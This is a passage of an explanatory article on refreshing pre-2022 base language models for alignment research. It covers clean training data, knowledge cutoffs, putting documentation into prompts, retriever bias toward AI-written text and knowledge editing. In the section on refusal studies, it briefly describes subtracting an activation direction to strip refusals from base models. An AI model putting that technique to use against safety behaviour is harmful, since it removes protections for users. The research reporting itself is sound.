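# Refreshing old base models: documentation in the prompt, knowledge editing and filtered continued pretraining

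## Old base models, stale knowledge and the return of chatbot text

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT start as base models, which developers then turn into assistants through post-training, a much shorter stage of training on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends.

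Some research in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, tries to find out what post-training does to a model. This research needs a starting point that post-training has not already influenced indirectly. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing share of the web has consisted of assistant text, which is text written by a chatbot or other post-trained model (human text about chatbots does not count). A clean base model is one whose training data held little or no assistant text. The safest way to get one is to pick a model with a training cutoff before November 2022. Such models are now old, and their training data contains nothing about later events or software, which lowers their scores on modern tests.

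There are three ways to bring an old base model up to date. Retrieval finds current documents relevant to a question and places them in the model's prompt. Knowledge editing calculates a change to a few weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Continued pretraining resumes next-token training on recent text, in this case after a filter has removed as much AI-written text as it can.

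### Why the starting point has to be clean

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives the example of 0.6 billion tokens of fine-tuning dialogues against 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. The dialogues show a user asking and an assistant answering well. Often, annotators then choose the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that this network scores highly. Before post-training, a base model given a question may continue with more questions, since questions often come in lists. *GPT-J 6B*, the documentation page for a base model that Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released in 2021, warns users not to expect responses like ChatGPT's, because GPT-J never had that kind of fine-tuning.

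Comparing a model before and after post-training is a misleading way to measure what post-training adds if the base model already has some of the trait from its pretraining data. Refusal of harmful requests is an example. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, a September 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, a research team gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and counted the completions that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the time on average, against 90% for their chat versions. It therefore looked as though post-training mostly strengthens a tendency that models already have from pretraining.

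But two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, had trained on data from after ChatGPT's release, and leaked ChatGPT transcripts could have taught them to refuse. The team looked more closely at the third, Meta's LLaMA 1, whose data predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half the requests, but its refusals were different. They were short and blunt, and when the researchers pushed the model towards refusing, it often claimed not to understand. The team also tried subtracting from each model's internal activations the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. This almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but did not work on base LLaMA 1. Leaked transcripts would explain the difference, but so would LLaMA 1 being a weaker model, or changes in pretraining methods. The team did not settle which explanation was right, and would have struggled to with only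 one old model in the sample.

Developers sometimes include assistant text in pretraining data on purpose. Commenters on the same post pointed out that the Qwen2 developers report mixing "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining, along with synthetic text from earlier Qwen models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without chat formatting. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, as a chatbot would. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Qwen2.5-Math base models scored about 60% higher when given only the question than when given the traditional four worked examples first. Liu and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data included questions joined to their answers. A researcher who measured the gain from reinforcement learning against the lower score would credit the training with something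 the base model could already do.

The choice of base model also changes what an experiment finds. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) noted that most earlier work had used only Qwen2.5, applied reinforcement learning to a range of base models, and found distinct patterns across them. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found a bias towards harmless outcomes in most post-trained models even when they were predicting the user's words rather than the assistant's, so it is unclear exactly what post-training installs. A clean base model would narrow down the possible answers. If *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is right that the effects of AI-related text in pretraining persist through post-training, then giving different base models identical post-training does not remove the differences between them.

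It would be hard to confirm that a recent base model is free of chatbot text. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining across 17 model families, stresses that access to a model's weights does not bring access to its training data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot rule out that the Llama and Mistral base models were trained on other models' outputs. It prefers OpenAI's older davinci-002, which it likens to steel made before the first nuclear tests. But OpenAI has not released davinci-002's weights, so outside researchers cannot edit them.

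### The usual candidates

Most of the open candidates come from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and were trained on the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of 22 English-language sources. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) dates the collection to June through September 2020. The arXiv papers and GitHub code run to 1 July 2020, and the latest material, Hacker News comments, runs to 20 September, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. The datasheet describes the contents as human-authored, and although one component consists of mathematics problems generated by a program, none of the Pile is assistant text.

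In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained two models at each of eight sizes, one on the full Pile and one on a copy reduced to 207 billion tokens by removing near-duplicates. They published 154 checkpoints of each model, with tools for reconstructing exactly which text it was trained on at each step. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) trained the largest of EleutherAI's models.

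| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Context length (tokens) | Latest training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 2,048 | September 2020 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 402 billion | 2,048 | September 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | about 472 billion | 2,048 | September 2020 |

The context length is the most text a model can handle at once, including both prompt and answer. These models' limit of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, leaves little room for documentation, and one long reference page can fill it. The models were also trained on very few tokens by current standards, so they are weaker at reading and reasoning than their parameter counts might suggest. This makes any remedy that relies on the model to use new text well less likely to work. The original training data is public, however, which helps anyone who wants to resume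 training without destroying what the model has already learned.

Other options include GPT-Neo (up to 2.7 billion parameters), which was also trained on the Pile, and BLOOM, a multilingual model of up to 176 billion parameters that uses data collected up to 2021. LLaMA 1, with up to 65 billion parameters, draws on web crawls up to 2020 and a Wikipedia copy from August 2022, so its data narrowly predates the spread of chatbot text. The oldest data belongs to talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present as "vintage" in *Introducing talkie*. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). That text contains no chatbot output, but a knowledge gap of some 95 years makes the model a poor subject for a test of modern programming.

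Even a model trained without chatbot text can behave like an assistant. The Pile contains questions and answers from Stack Exchange and years of chat logs in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. When a contributor to the LessWrong discussion tried harmful requests on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, it refused 13% of them. With a preamble describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them. A model can learn to refuse from the many written examples of people declining requests.

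Stated cutoffs need checking too. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured which month's versions each model predicted best. They call that month the effective cutoff. For GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, it fell around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. For RedPajama, a later model whose data includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, it fell in 2019, because web crawls are full of old copies of the same articles. RedPajama's knowledge of Wikipedia is therefore older than Pythia's, and its data may also include some assistant text, because its last crawl dates from January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release.

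Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists Anthropic's stated cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4 as January 2025, but the model's answer is April 2024, and the benchmark detects breaks in its knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024. Indirect measures are more reliable. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) infers the year a base model treats as the present from the verb tense it is more likely to produce after phrases like "In 2020 there". Across 13 base models, the inferred year closely tracked the pretraining cutoff.

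### Four kinds of stale knowledge

A model that stopped in 2020 is out of date in several ways, and they call for different repairs.

Some facts have changed since the model was trained. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who takes tax advice from a model without realising that its tax code is out of date. The new answer has to displace one that used to be correct, and this is hard to score. *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026), which compares a Norwegian model with the base model it was trained from, notes that its scoring cannot distinguish a model that holds an old figure from one that has learned the law's history but picked the wrong year. A question that doesn't state its date can easily lead a model to pick the wrong year, especially if the model treats 2020 as the present.

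Other things are newer than the training data. The Pile, for example, covers the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic but stops before the first vaccines. A base model trained on it has no outdated answer about the vaccines to override, but it also has no knowledge of them to build on, and it will usually produce a plausible continuation whether or not it has the facts.

The data analysis library pandas removed its `DataFrame.append` method in version 2.0, released in April 2023. Code written for the old version is common on GitHub up to July 2020, so a model trained on the Pile was trained on many examples of a call that now fails. Unlike a changed tax rate, a single changed interface can break an otherwise correct program.

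Old base models also lack newer words and conventions, such as "vibe coding" or the habit of wrapping a model's reasoning in special tags before its answer. These are hard to write down as a list of facts because they consist of small shifts in how people write about everything, but they can greatly affect a model's score. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 on the five mathematics benchmarks when given the bare question and 0.0 when given the same questions in a template with reasoning tags, even though its knowledge of mathematics was the same in both cases. In the refusal experiments, base Gemma 2 mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when the researchers used the chat format of its post-trained version.

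The two aims of a refresh also conflict over conventions. Chat formats and reasoning tags are recent conventions that an old model lacks, and they are also the format of assistant text. Teaching them thoroughly would raise the score but defeat the purpose of using an old model, so a refresh ought to leave some of the gap between old and new models in place.

### How much a few years cost

The best controlled evidence on the age of pretraining data comes from the early chatbot period. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters that differed only in whether their web text ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. They used five tasks with training and test examples sorted by year: two on news, two on Twitter posts and one on scientific papers. They fine-tuned every model separately on each year's training examples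 and tested it on every year's test examples. Since all the models received the same fine-tuning, any systematic difference between them had to come from pretraining.

Each year of mismatch between the pretraining data and the test lowered performance by 0.41 points on average. The drop was largest on the news tasks, at 0.59 and 0.73 points a year, and was between 0.23 and 0.28 on the other three. The correlation between years of mismatch and lost performance averaged 0.61. The loss was steeper when the test was newer than the data, as it is for every old base model. Performance also fell when the data was newer than the test, and models with 2022 data did worse than models with older data on tests from the Obama years. A much smaller model, with 20 million parameters, showed no clear effect. In the published version, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) add that frozen benchmarks therefore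 give a subtle advantage to models with older data.

Fine-tuning did not repair the loss, even with a full set of training examples from the same year as the test. Researchers running alignment experiments therefore cannot expect post-training on current dialogues to remove the effects of an old base model's outdated pretraining. Further pretraining might still work, since several years of web text contain far more information than a few thousand labelled tweets.

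At 0.41 points a year, the loss over the six years since the Pile would be about 2.5 points. This is an extrapolation from models far smaller than today's, on tasks like summarising an article or classifying a tweet, with the relevant text supplied to the model. None of the tasks directly tested knowledge of facts from after the cutoff, and on a test that does, an old model can fail nearly every question. The figure is better read as the loss in performance from age on tasks that do not obviously depend on recent knowledge.

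In the same experiment, a year's mismatch in the *fine-tuning* data lowered scores by 2.84 points, about seven times as much. This is surely due in part to how closely fine-tuning examples resemble the test. Still, the result suggests that a modest amount of text seen late in training can have a large effect. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to refresh an old model with little further training, but less encouraging if some of the late text is assistant text.

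### Measuring a refresh

The knowledge gap is the difference in score between an old model and a comparable current one that is due to what happened after the old model's cutoff. The natural measure of a remedy is the fraction of it that the remedy removes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{refreshed score} - \text{old score}}{\text{current score} - \text{old score}}$$

If the old model scores 40, the current model 70 and the refreshed model 55, the gap closed is 15/30, or one half.

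Much depends on how comparable the two models are. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tests Pythia alongside Qwen3 and lists their training data as 300 billion and 36 trillion tokens, a ratio of 120. Most of the difference between two such models has nothing to do with how recent their data is. Suppose that in the example above only 10 of the 30 points come from events after 2020 and the other 20 from better training. Then a perfect update would bring the old model to 50, and the formula would give a gap closed of one third. A refreshed score of 55 would mean that the remedy had done more than update the model, perhaps by giving it answers that it could not have worked out for itself. One partial check is to score both models on questions whose answers have not changed since before 2020, and to subtract the difference from the denominator. This correction is rough, because newer models do slightly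 worse on old material.

The current model is contaminated with assistant text. Some of its 70 points may come from that text, as the Qwen2.5 scores on bare questions suggest, and recovering those points should not be a goal of a clean refresh. Noise also matters when the gap is small. If the true gap is 2.5 points, an error of one point in the refreshed score changes the share of the gap closed by 40 percentage points.

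The amount of chatbot text that a remedy lets in can be estimated, although no single number fully describes that text. For continued pretraining, the amount is the size of the new corpus times the leftover share, which is the fraction of the filtered corpus that is still assistant text. The leftover share depends on how much of the recent web AI wrote and how well the filter works. A corpus of 60 billion tokens with a leftover share of 1% contains 0.6 billion tokens of assistant text, as much as all the fine-tuning dialogues in Šekrst's example. Spread thinly through ordinary web pages, this text would presumably have less effect than a curated set of dialogues at the end of training, but the effect is not obviously negligible.

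A chatbot-written page that retrieval adds to the prompt can affect only the answer to that question, but assistant text in continued pretraining changes the weights used in every later experiment. Retrieved pages can easily affect the weights by accident too, if a researcher post-trains the model on transcripts that include them.

The old model is the baseline for testing whether a refresh changes behavior. If Pythia refuses 13% of a set of harmful requests before a refresh and 40% after it, its behavior has changed, provided that the prompts are identical. This condition matters because one preamble greatly changed the same model's behavior. Even with identical prompts, the cause may not be assistant text. People have written a great deal about chatbots since 2022, including what they refuse to do and how they phrase their refusals, so a model trained only on human writing from those years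 would still learn what a chatbot sounds like.

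## Putting current documentation in the prompt

The quickest way to give an old model new information is to put it in the prompt. The weights don't change, so deleting the document gives back the original clean base model. But older base models often make poor use of new text.

### The pandas example, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants GPT-J to write a line of code that puts the rows of a table called `march` below those of a table called `sales`. In code from before July 2020, where the GitHub part of GPT-J's training data ends, a common way to do this with pandas was:

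```python
sales = sales.append(march, ignore_index=True)
```

Since pandas 2.0 this line raises an error, because tables (DataFrames) no longer have an `append` method. The replacement, `pandas.concat`, already existed in 2020, so GPT-J's training data surely contains examples of it too. The prompt therefore only has to make the model more likely to use `pandas.concat` than `append`, without teaching it a new function.

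A researcher who knows about the change can paste the relevant passage into the prompt. Otherwise a program has to find it, usually with a neural retriever, which converts the question and every available document into vectors and picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. Including whole pages wastes space in the prompt. The system in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) searches the web for the official documentation of each library a task needs, then keeps only the import statements and short snippets of working code.

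Formatting comes next. An assistant will usually follow an instruction to use the current version of pandas. A base model just continues text, so the prompt has to be a text whose most natural continuation is the answer. One option is to imitate a page of documentation that breaks off in the middle of an example:

```
Notes on pandas 2.0 (April 2023)

pandas 2.0 removed DataFrame.append. Use pandas.concat instead.

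pandas.concat(objs, axis=0, ignore_index=False)
  objs: list of DataFrames, joined in the order given
  ignore_index: if True, number the rows of the result from 0

Example 1. Add one row to the table "prices".

import pandas as pd
new_row = pd.DataFrame({"item": ["milk"], "cost": [2]})
prices = pd.concat([prices, new_row], ignore_index=True)

Example 2. Add the rows of the table "march" to the table "sales".

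import pandas as pd
sales =
```

The model can now get the right answer, `pd.concat([sales, march], ignore_index=True)`, by copying the call in Example 1 and changing the names. The prompt ends at the equals sign with no space after it, because these models' tokenizers usually join a space to the word that follows.

Prompts for factual questions need equally plain layouts. The templates in *RA-DIT* (2023) put "Background:" before a retrieved passage and the question after the passage. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) numbers the documents, gives each a title, and ends the prompt with "Question:" and "Answer:". It places the most relevant document last, next to the question.

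Finally, the researcher has to extract the answer. A base model does not stop after answering, and after Example 2 it would probably write an Example 3. A program can cut the output at the first blank line or allow only a few tokens. If there are only two or three possible answers, the researcher can skip generation and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each one as a continuation. *Memory vs. Context?* used both methods and found that their results correlated highly.

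### Fitting it into 2,048 tokens

The prompt above takes roughly 200 tokens, a tenth of the context window of GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia. The count is higher for GPT-J, whose tokenizer uses several tokens for each run of spaces in indented code, while GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia use one.

For a larger sample, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024), in *CodeUpdateArena*, give average lengths for 161 invented changes to Python functions. A docstring (the short official description of a function) takes 129 tokens, the statement of a problem 139 and a solution 174. The number of docstrings that fit alongside one problem and its solution is therefore

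$$\frac{2048 - 139 - 174}{129} \approx 13.$$

Thirteen is enough for a short program, but these docstrings are much briefer than a full reference page.

One way round the limit is to run the model several times with one document in each prompt and combine the predictions. In the usual formulation, which Cuconasu and colleagues set out, the probability of the next token $y_i$ of the answer to a question $q$ is a weighted average over the documents $d$:

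$$P(y_i \mid q, y_{<i}) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid q)\, P(y_i \mid q, d, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, and $P(d \mid q)$ is the weight that the retriever gives to each document. Ten documents then need ten runs, but the context window doesn't have to be longer. The method works when one of the documents contains the answer, but it doesn't help when the answer depends on reading two documents together, because no run includes both.

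Lengthening the window takes more than changing a setting. These models encode word order by rotating the vectors that attention compares, each by an angle proportional to its token's position, so how strongly one token attends to another depends partly on the distance between them. That distance never exceeded 2,047 in training, and predictions quickly deteriorate beyond it. A common way to reach a window of 8,192 tokens is to divide every position by four, which brings all the positions back into the range seen in training, and then train the model further on long documents until it adjusts to the finer spacing. This changes the weights and requires more text, but the text need not be recent. Long books and papers from the Pile would do, and they contain no chatbot output.

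### How much documentation restores

Most measurements come from code, where a program can check the answer by running it. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems, each depending on a documented change between versions of a library. Hidden tests run the code with the specified version installed. In one problem, GPT-4o mini set the smoothing of a seaborn plot with a parameter that version 0.13 had replaced. To test retrieval, the team collected 536 pieces of documentation and gave each model the three that a retriever ranked highest. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 48.5% to 58.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 48.8% to 56.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.0% to 56.7%.

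These gains may understate how much documentation can help, because the retriever found only about half of the relevant documents. But most of the library versions date from 2021 to 2023, a period that most of the models' training data covers, so the benchmark tests whether a model can pick the right version from several it was trained on. An old base model faces a harder problem, because it was not trained on anything about the new version.

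CodeUpdateArena is closer to that situation because its changes are fictional. GPT-4 generated both the changes and 670 problems that require them. One example is a new `reverse` argument for a NumPy sorting function. A solution counts only if it passes the tests with the changed function installed and fails some of them with the original. With the docstring in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 2.9% to 58.7% and GPT-4's from 2.7% to 34.1%. Three open models of about 7 billion parameters gained much less. CodeLlama rose from 4.4% to 6.7%, and two versions of DeepSeek-Coder rose from 2.9% to 10.3% and from 3.2% to 11.8%.

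With the docstring in the prompt, 32.0% of CodeLlama's solutions passed the tests, but only about a fifth of those depended on the update, and the rest would have worked before it. For Claude, the stronger model, 86% of passing solutions depended on the update.

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of the documentation matter. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions a library offers to other programs.) They collected functions that Python libraries had added or changed since December 2023, and kept only the tasks a model failed in three attempts without help. In their main test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, solved fewer than 1% of 1,670 tasks without documentation.

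| In the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Description of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |
| All of the above, but found by a retriever | 51.0% |

Usage examples alone restored nearly as much as the complete documentation, while a prose description alone was almost useless. Adding the list of parameters to the examples helped little when a function was new. When an existing function had changed, it raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4%, probably because an example does not show which old usage no longer works. The pandas prompt includes both examples and parameters because the usage of `append` has changed.

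The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 70% on one benchmark, while others of its size scored about 10% on CodeUpdateArena. Usage examples explain only part of the difference, since the names and parameters alone brought the Qwen model to 43%. It is also a newer and stronger model, and for each task it had to fill a gap in an existing program. Liu, Peng and colleagues also dropped any task that a strong model could not solve with the documentation. The original examples suited the tasks to some extent, since scores fell when the team replaced them with examples that had not been used to build the benchmark.

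Results on real changes fall in between. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to popular Python libraries. With only a short note describing the change, 75% of outputs made some attempt to use it, and 43% of those ran. With full documentation, 93% made some attempt, and 66% of those ran. Multiplying each pair of figures suggests that the share of all outputs that both attempted the change and ran rose from about 32% to about 62%.

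Every result quoted here from these four studies comes from a post-trained model. The evidence is mixed on whether a base model would do worse. Cuconasu and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on factual questions, with passages from Wikipedia in the prompt. On the Natural Questions dataset, the base version of Llama 2 7B answered 23.9% of questions correctly with one passage, and the chat version 16.1%. With ten passages, the scores were 31.5% and 21.1%. Base models scored higher in almost every such comparison, but the scoring favoured them. Answers to Natural Questions could be no longer than 15 tokens, and a chat model may use up most of those on an opening like "Based on the provided documents". *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) found the opposite on the same dataset, where training on instructions raised a model's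 score with retrieved passages from 24.4% to 29.8%.

Lack of post-training is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than lack of general ability. CodeLlama learned from several times as much text as GPT-J or Pythia, yet it made little use of docstrings. The Pile models would probably do no better with docstrings alone and would depend heavily on worked examples they can copy.

### When the old answer wins

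Even when the prompt contains the right documentation, a model may answer from what it learned in training. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) studied this with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. The more often a country's name occurred in the training data, the more likely Pythia-1.4B was to ignore the prompt and answer with the real capital. *Memory vs. Context?* repeated the experiment on 31 models and found the same pattern in most of them, including every Pythia model but the smallest. Larger models also tended to give the memorised answer more often. This suggests that documentation will work less well in the pandas example, because `append` was a very common call. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026) similarly observed that retrieved documentation helps most with less common libraries.

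The layout of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement 29% of the time when the question came straight after it, and 93% of the time when 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells came in between. In other model families, the same filler often had the opposite effect. Pythia followed the statement less often when the filler was a list of other countries' capitals or an encyclopedia entry on the country in question. Filling a prompt with notes on other pandas functions might have a similar effect, although nobody seems to have tested this. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it was the only change that helped all 31 models.

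A document in the prompt can fall just short of changing a model's answer. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) told Llama 2 7B Chat that the official language of France is English, then asked for the official language of the country of Marcellin Champagnat, a French priest. A model chooses between tokens according to their scores (logits), and a difference of $x$ between two logits makes one token $e^x$ times as probable as the other. Without the statement, the logit for "French" was 7.06 higher than the logit for "English", which made "French" over 1,000 times as probable. With the statement, the difference shrank to 0.52, which made "French" 1.7 times as probable, so a model that always picks the most probable token would still answer "French".

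Drawing several samples would sometimes produce the new answer, which is useful for code because tests can pick out the version that runs. Bi and colleagues instead compare the model's predictions under two prompts, one asking it to rely on the context and the other on memory, and boost the tokens that the first prompt favours. For a base model, which may not follow such instructions, a researcher could compare predictions with and without the document. A researcher could also end the pandas prompt at `sales = pd.`, which rules out `sales.append`, but this reveals part of the answer and would inflate a test score.

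Stronger models make the same mistake. Ashik and colleagues examined 195 outputs that failed to adopt a change even when the prompt contained full documentation and asked the model to reason and check its work. The model left the change out altogether in 42% of them, used only the old function in 16%, and mixed old and new in 12%. GPT-4o mini, for example, had documentation for the new NumPy function `unique_values` but called the older `unique`. Among outputs that did adopt the change, asking models to reason and then check their own code raised the share that ran from 66% to about 74%, but a base model has not been trained to follow such a request.

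### Finding and combining the right documents

The pandas prompt works because the researcher already knows what changed. A person who wants to add rows to a table has no reason to search for a notice about `append`, and a search for "add rows" may return old tutorials that recommend it. *DeepGroundRepair* describes a general gap between the wording of a task and the names of the functions it needs.

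In NovelAPIBench, the same model scored 71.4% when given the right documentation and 51.0% when a retriever had to find it among the documentation of other functions. Failed searches explain only part of this drop, because on 960 tasks where the retriever found the right function, the score was still 6.4 points lower than with that function's documentation alone. The retriever may have returned only part of the documentation, or the irrelevant material returned with it may have distracted the model.

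Live web search is no better on the available evidence. Misra and colleagues tested models as agents that could search the web but not run code. Searching with DuckDuckGo, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 46.0% of the problems, compared with 45.1% when simply asked for an answer, and GPT-4o fell from 49.1% to 23.9%. The format of the agent's task may partly explain GPT-4o's large drop.

Letting the program fail first often works better. Under pandas 2.0, the old line produces an error that includes the name `append`, and searching for that name turns up the notice of its removal. The error can help even without a search. When Misra and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the error from a sample test, its success rate on the hidden tests rose from 48.5% to 63.4%, a larger gain than from retrieved documentation. A program can also check every function in a draft against the installed library and fetch documentation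 for any that no longer exist. Neither method catches a function that still runs but now gives a different result.

Some questions require the model to combine several pieces of information. In another of Bi and colleagues' tests, the prompt places London in Australia and asks which continent the band Blur comes from. The model has to recall that Blur comes from London and combine this with the statement in the prompt, but it answered "Europe". Writing code often requires combining information too, because one program may call five functions that have all changed. NovelAPIBench has only one target function per task, so models would probably do worse on such programs than its scores suggest.

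### An extreme case: Python for a model from 1930

talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, shows how far a prompt can go when the training data contains nothing on the subject at all. Levine and colleagues gave it and smaller models of the same kind HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The models did solve some problems, and larger ones solved slightly more. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small modification of an example. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing one plus sign to a minus.

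To measure how much the old data hurts performance, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on recent web text, which includes code. They report that the vintage models do far worse than their modern counterparts on HumanEval. A few examples evidently aren't enough to teach a model a programming language, though they can convey a pattern.

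Comparing talkie with its twin also shows that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. On general knowledge tests, removing the questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved talkie's deficit. The team suspects that much of the remainder comes from poor scans and the different subjects of old books, neither of which documentation in the prompt can fix. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

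Modern documentation is unfamiliar text to an old base model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that talkie scores 1.14 bits per byte on text from before its cutoff and 1.61 on later text (higher is worse). But Llama 3.1 8B shows almost the same proportional increase across its 2023 cutoff, so the ratio is a poor guide to how many years a model is behind.

### Where chatbot text gets in

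Recent documentation may itself be written by an AI assistant, as it often was in these experiments. GPT-4 wrote the docstrings in CodeUpdateArena. In NovelAPIBench, a language model generated the usage examples, which were the most helpful part of the documentation. Much of the evidence that documentation helps therefore comes from AI-written documentation.

A base model tends to continue in the style of its prompt. For example, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia refused every harmful request after a preamble about a polite assistant. If a retrieved page has a chatbot's cheerful tone and bulleted lists, the answer may well have them too. Tests of the model's own style or willingness to refuse should therefore leave out retrieved pages, which would otherwise affect the results.

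Retrievers can make this worse by choosing AI-written pages over human ones, which is called source bias. Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that neural retrievers ranked AI-written passages above human passages with the same meaning. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found that this preference depends on how the retriever was trained. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that contain both human passages and AI-written versions of them. They scored each retriever by taking the share of the top five places that went to human passages and subtracting the share that went to AI-written ones, with higher places weighted more. A score of 0 means no preference, and a negative score means a preference for AI-written text.

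Five of the retrievers were trained on search queries paired with passages people had marked as relevant. All five scored below zero on all 14 collections, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results, and some clearly favoured human text. To check whether training on relevance labels was the cause, Huang and colleagues took three retrievers that had not been trained this way and trained them on MS MARCO, a large labelled dataset. All three moved towards AI-written text. On MS MARCO itself, Contriever's score fell from 0.280 to 0.012, meaning the share of top places held by human text dropped from 64% to about 51%.

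Their explanation is that passages people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest and use slightly more specific vocabulary, as do AI-written passages. A retriever that learns to rank passages with those features higher will also rank AI text higher. Fluency and ranking are only very weakly linked in their data, so fluency is unlikely to explain all of the bias. Correcting for such features, either in the choice of training examples or in the trained retriever's vectors, reduced the bias.

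It would be sensible to check a retriever's preference before using it with an old base model, and to bypass the retriever where possible. A program that knows a function's name can look up the page directly. It can also read the function's parameters from the installed library, which avoids chatbot prose but provides no examples. Sometimes a human-written page from before ChatGPT's release covers a change made after it. The pandas developers announced in January 2022, with version 1.4, that `append` was deprecated and that `concat` should replace it.

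Chatbot text in a prompt can reach the weights only if someone later trains on the results, for instance by saving the model's best answers and using them as demonstrations. A common precaution is to mask the prompt, which means leaving its tokens out of the loss (the quantity that training reduces). For an example consisting of a document $d$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$, the masked loss is

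$$L = -\sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid d, q, y_{<i}).$$

The sum covers only the answer. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* likewise counted only the assistant's last response when it trained its models on conversations. This masking keeps training from directly making the document's sentences more probable. But any phrase or habit that the model copied into its answer is part of $y$, so training fully reinforces it. If the researcher also removes the document from the saved examples, perhaps to save space, the model learns to produce the same answer, including the borrowed style, without the document in the prompt.

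A model can pick up chatbot style even when the loss includes no chatbot text. To make talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues first trained it on examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference books. They then had talkie answer a range of prompts, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers, and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. Although talkie generated all of these answers itself, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version produced listicles after this stage.

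## Editing single facts in the weights

Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so the model may still give the old answer even when a document in the prompt contradicts it. Knowledge editing changes the weights themselves. The developers of the two best-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, tested them on GPT-2 XL (a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019), GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. All three models predate ChatGPT, so, unusually, the original results apply directly to clean base models.

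### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

Inside these models, each token is a vector that passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a typical model's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe what such a block computes as a lookup:

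$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, each $k_i$ is a key, each $v_i$ is its value, and $f$ turns negative numbers into zero or nearly zero. If $x$ resembles a key, the block adds a large amount of that key's value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same description and notes that a block typically has four times as many keys as $x$ has entries. In GPT-J that makes 16,384 keys per layer.

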